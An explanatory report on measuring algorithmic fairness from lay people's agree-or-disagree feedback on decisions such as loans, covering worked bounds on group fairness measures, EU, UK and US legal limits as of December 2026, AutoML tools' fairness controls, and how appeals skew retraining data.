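Test participants may find it easier to say whether they agree with a decision than what it should have been. Telukunta and Nadendla (2023), in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders*, worked out which group fairness measures a developer can calculate from agree-or-disagree answers. Their motivating example is a system that matches donated kidneys to patients. Patients and donors lack the medical knowledge to assess a kidney but may still have a view on the system's decision.

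The method compares the system's decisions with a participant's opinions, not with what later happened. So equal opportunity, for instance, applies to the people the participant considers qualified, whether or not they would repay a loan.

Suppose a lender offers applicants a low interest rate, a high rate or no loan, and one participant reviews 100 applicants from the same group.

| Decision | Applicants | Participant agrees | Participant disagrees |
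|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| High rate | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| No loan | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Write S for the share of the group that receives a decision, and D for the share of those applicants for whom the participant disagrees with it. The developer can calculate two measures exactly and compare them between groups:

Accuracy equality compares 1 − Σ D × S, which here is 66/100 = 66%

Calibration compares 1 − D for each decision, which for the low rate is 36/40 = 90%

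Equal opportunity is harder to measure because the participant's answers give only a range. The measure is the share of applicants who got the low rate among all those to whom the participant would have given it. The participant approved of 36 low rates and disagreed with 30 of the other decisions, but didn't say what those 30 applicants should have received. If none of them should have had the low rate, the share is 36/36, or 100%. If all of them should have, it is 36/66, or 55%.

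Telukunta and Nadendla use a wider range, with an upper limit of 100% and this lower limit for decision k:

(1 − Dₖ)Sₖ / ((1 − Dₖ)Sₖ + share of the group that received any other decision) = 0.36/(0.36 + 0.60) = 37.5%

Their limit is lower than 55% because it counts all 60 other applicants as people who might have deserved the low rate. But the participant agreed with the decisions on 30 of them, which rules those 30 out.

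According to the paper, two other measures can also only be bounded. These are predictive equality, which compares false positive rates, and the overall misclassification rate, which is 1 minus the equal opportunity rate. The paper mistakenly presents the bound on the misclassification rate as a minimum when it is a maximum. For example, if the equal opportunity rate is at least 37.5%, the misclassification rate is at most 62.5%.

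Telukunta and Nadendla estimate the gap between two groups as the midpoint of its possible range. Because each group's upper limit is always 100%, the estimate equals half the difference between the groups' lower limits. With lower limits of 38% and 30%, the estimated gap is four percentage points, whatever the real gap is.

Telukunta and Nadendla tested the estimates on the answers of 400 online workers who had predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend, counting each prediction that differed from the tool's as a disagreement. The average errors were about 0.12 for equal opportunity, 0.17 for predictive equality and 0.15 for misclassification. Errors of this size could easily hide a gap of 0.10, which experts often treat as the limit. Some true values also fell outside the calculated bounds. Correct bounds follow from counting the recorded answers, so they hold however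 people reason. The possible explanation that Telukunta and Nadendla suggest, that people do not follow the rules of probability, therefore does not account for these values.

When a decision has only two possible outcomes, a participant who disagrees with a refusal wants an acceptance. The developer therefore knows the participant's opinion in every case and can calculate all these measures exactly. The bounds matter for systems that set interest rates, credit limits or risk scores.

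### Legal limits in December 2026

Feedback can lead a developer to use a protected attribute in two ways. Participants may want the attribute to count, for example because they think older applicants are more reliable. They may also want the model to offset a disadvantage, such as by setting a lower threshold for women. Participants' support does not make either use lawful.

In the EU, Directives 2000/43/EC and 2004/113/EC prohibit lenders from treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin or sex. Under both directives, member states may adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages, so a lender that wants to offset one should look for a basis in national law. From 20 November 2026, Directive (EU) 2023/2225 also requires national rules on consumer loans to protect legal residents from discrimination on grounds including nationality and age. Lenders may still offer different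 conditions if objective criteria justify them.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits less favourable treatment because of sex or race, which it defines to include nationality. A lender may consider age when assessing risk if it uses relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on. Section 158 allows proportionate action to overcome a disadvantage linked to a protected characteristic, which leaves some room for offsetting in lending. In recruitment, however, an employer may favour a candidate from a disadvantaged group only over someone who is no better qualified, and may not do so as a general policy.

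In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. The loan models that Taka and colleagues retrained used gender and marital status as features. A US lender could not lawfully score applicants on those features, regardless of how participants set the sliders.

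US law also allows special-purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged applicants. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to restrict these programmes and to stop treating neutral lending rules with unequal effects as violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender should check the current text of Regulation B before relying on either rule. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore cannot equalise error rates on these tests by setting a separate threshold for each group, the method Hardt and colleagues use.

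The law can treat testing a model with group data differently from using that data to decide about an applicant. In the US, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's race or sex, except for mortgages and for tests of the lenders' own compliance, so many lenders have to estimate group membership. UK data protection law allows organisations to process some sensitive data to monitor equality, but they can't rely on that permission to make decisions about particular people.

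In July 2026, the EU widened its rule on using sensitive data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends the rule to organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that develop them. The rule covers special categories of data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender or age. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, organisations may use this data only if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate for the purpose. They must also give no other party access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

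Under these conditions, a lender could not rely on this rule to show outside participants the ethnic origin of real applicants, so it would need to use invented applicants. A model that needs each new applicant's ethnic origin to offset a disadvantage would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data.

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. The July regulation postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

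A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This could matter for a lender that retrains an older model after December 2027. Adding relabelled cases may leave the design unchanged, but removing features or adding fairness constraints looks more like a change of design. Official technical standards are of little help so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, and that the others are still under development.

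### What companies do now

Many employers and lenders don't build models from scratch. AutoML tools choose and tune a model automatically, so staff without training in data science can produce one. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) compared eight of these tools for use in human resources. Four have a graphical interface (Dataiku, DataRobot, H2O AutoML Studio and Alteryx RapidMiner), and four are code libraries (AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret and H2O AutoML for Python).

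Most of the tools did not let users meaningfully adjust fairness settings or override decisions about fairness. Few could monitor bias after release, and very few displayed measures that compare groups, such as the gap in acceptance rates. Most showed only final figures without explaining what caused a bias or how a user's feedback affected it. Users of the code libraries often had to write their own code or add other software to examine fairness at all.

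Narayanan judged the interfaces by using them as a non-expert would, so the comparison does not show how HR staff cope with them. Narayanan also reports that vendors including DataRobot and Dataiku already offer tools for detecting bias, so a product can have such a tool and a non-expert still be unable to use it. For lay feedback, the lack of control is the bigger obstacle, because an HR department that collected job seekers' judgments would have few ways to put them into the model.

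No bank, employer or public agency seems to have reported by early December 2026 that it retrains a working decision model on lay people's fairness judgments. Lee and colleagues came close with the food-donation models they built with a charity, but they used past donations to compare the models' choices with the staff's. A company might retrain on such feedback without publishing that it does, but outsiders then couldn't check the effect. Taka and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which organisations ask lay people to mark a model's decisions before release and at intervals afterwards, to check that the model stays fair. This would give a lender experience with feedback before it let the feedback change any decisions.

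### Appeals after release

Once a model is in use, people who appeal against its decisions provide feedback that an online panel can't, because they know their own circumstances and have a stake in the result. For example, someone refused because of a gap in employment can explain that they were caring for a parent, which the application form may not have asked about.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally entitles people to contest a fully automated decision that has serious effects on them and to have a human review it. UK law has similar safeguards. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal but does not give applicants a general right to have it reviewed. A lender that wants to learn from appeals should record the applicant's reasons as well as the result, because the result reflects the judgment of the employee who reviewed the case.

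Appeals are a biased sample. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 100 of the refusals in each group are unfair. People in group A know the system better and have more time, so they appeal more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Share of these people who appeal | 40% | 10% |
| Corrected cases available for retraining | 40 | 10 |

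Even if all these appeals succeed, the developer has four times as many corrections for group A as for group B. Retraining on them could make the model more generous to people like those in group A and create a gap between the groups. If the new model then refuses fewer people from group A, the next round of appeals will reflect that bias too.

The developer could give each correction from group B four times the weight of one from group A. This restores the balance only if the people in group B who appeal resemble those who do not. Those who appeal may well be the most confident or best educated members of the group, and the extra weight would then magnify their concerns and still leave out everyone else's. The lender also has to estimate how many unfairly refused people do not appeal, which it can't learn from the appeals.

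People who receive a loan have no reason to appeal, so appeals also leave out complaints about acceptances, which made up most of the "unfair" marks in the study by Nakao and colleagues. Successful appeals only change refusals to acceptances, so a model retrained only on them would tend to lend more to everybody, whether or not they could repay.

A lender can reduce both problems by having people review a random sample of its decisions, including acceptances and uncontested refusals. If reviewers find unfair refusals in group B far more often than its appeals suggest, the appeals process is missing those applicants. The lender can then contact them directly and train on the random sample instead of the appeals.
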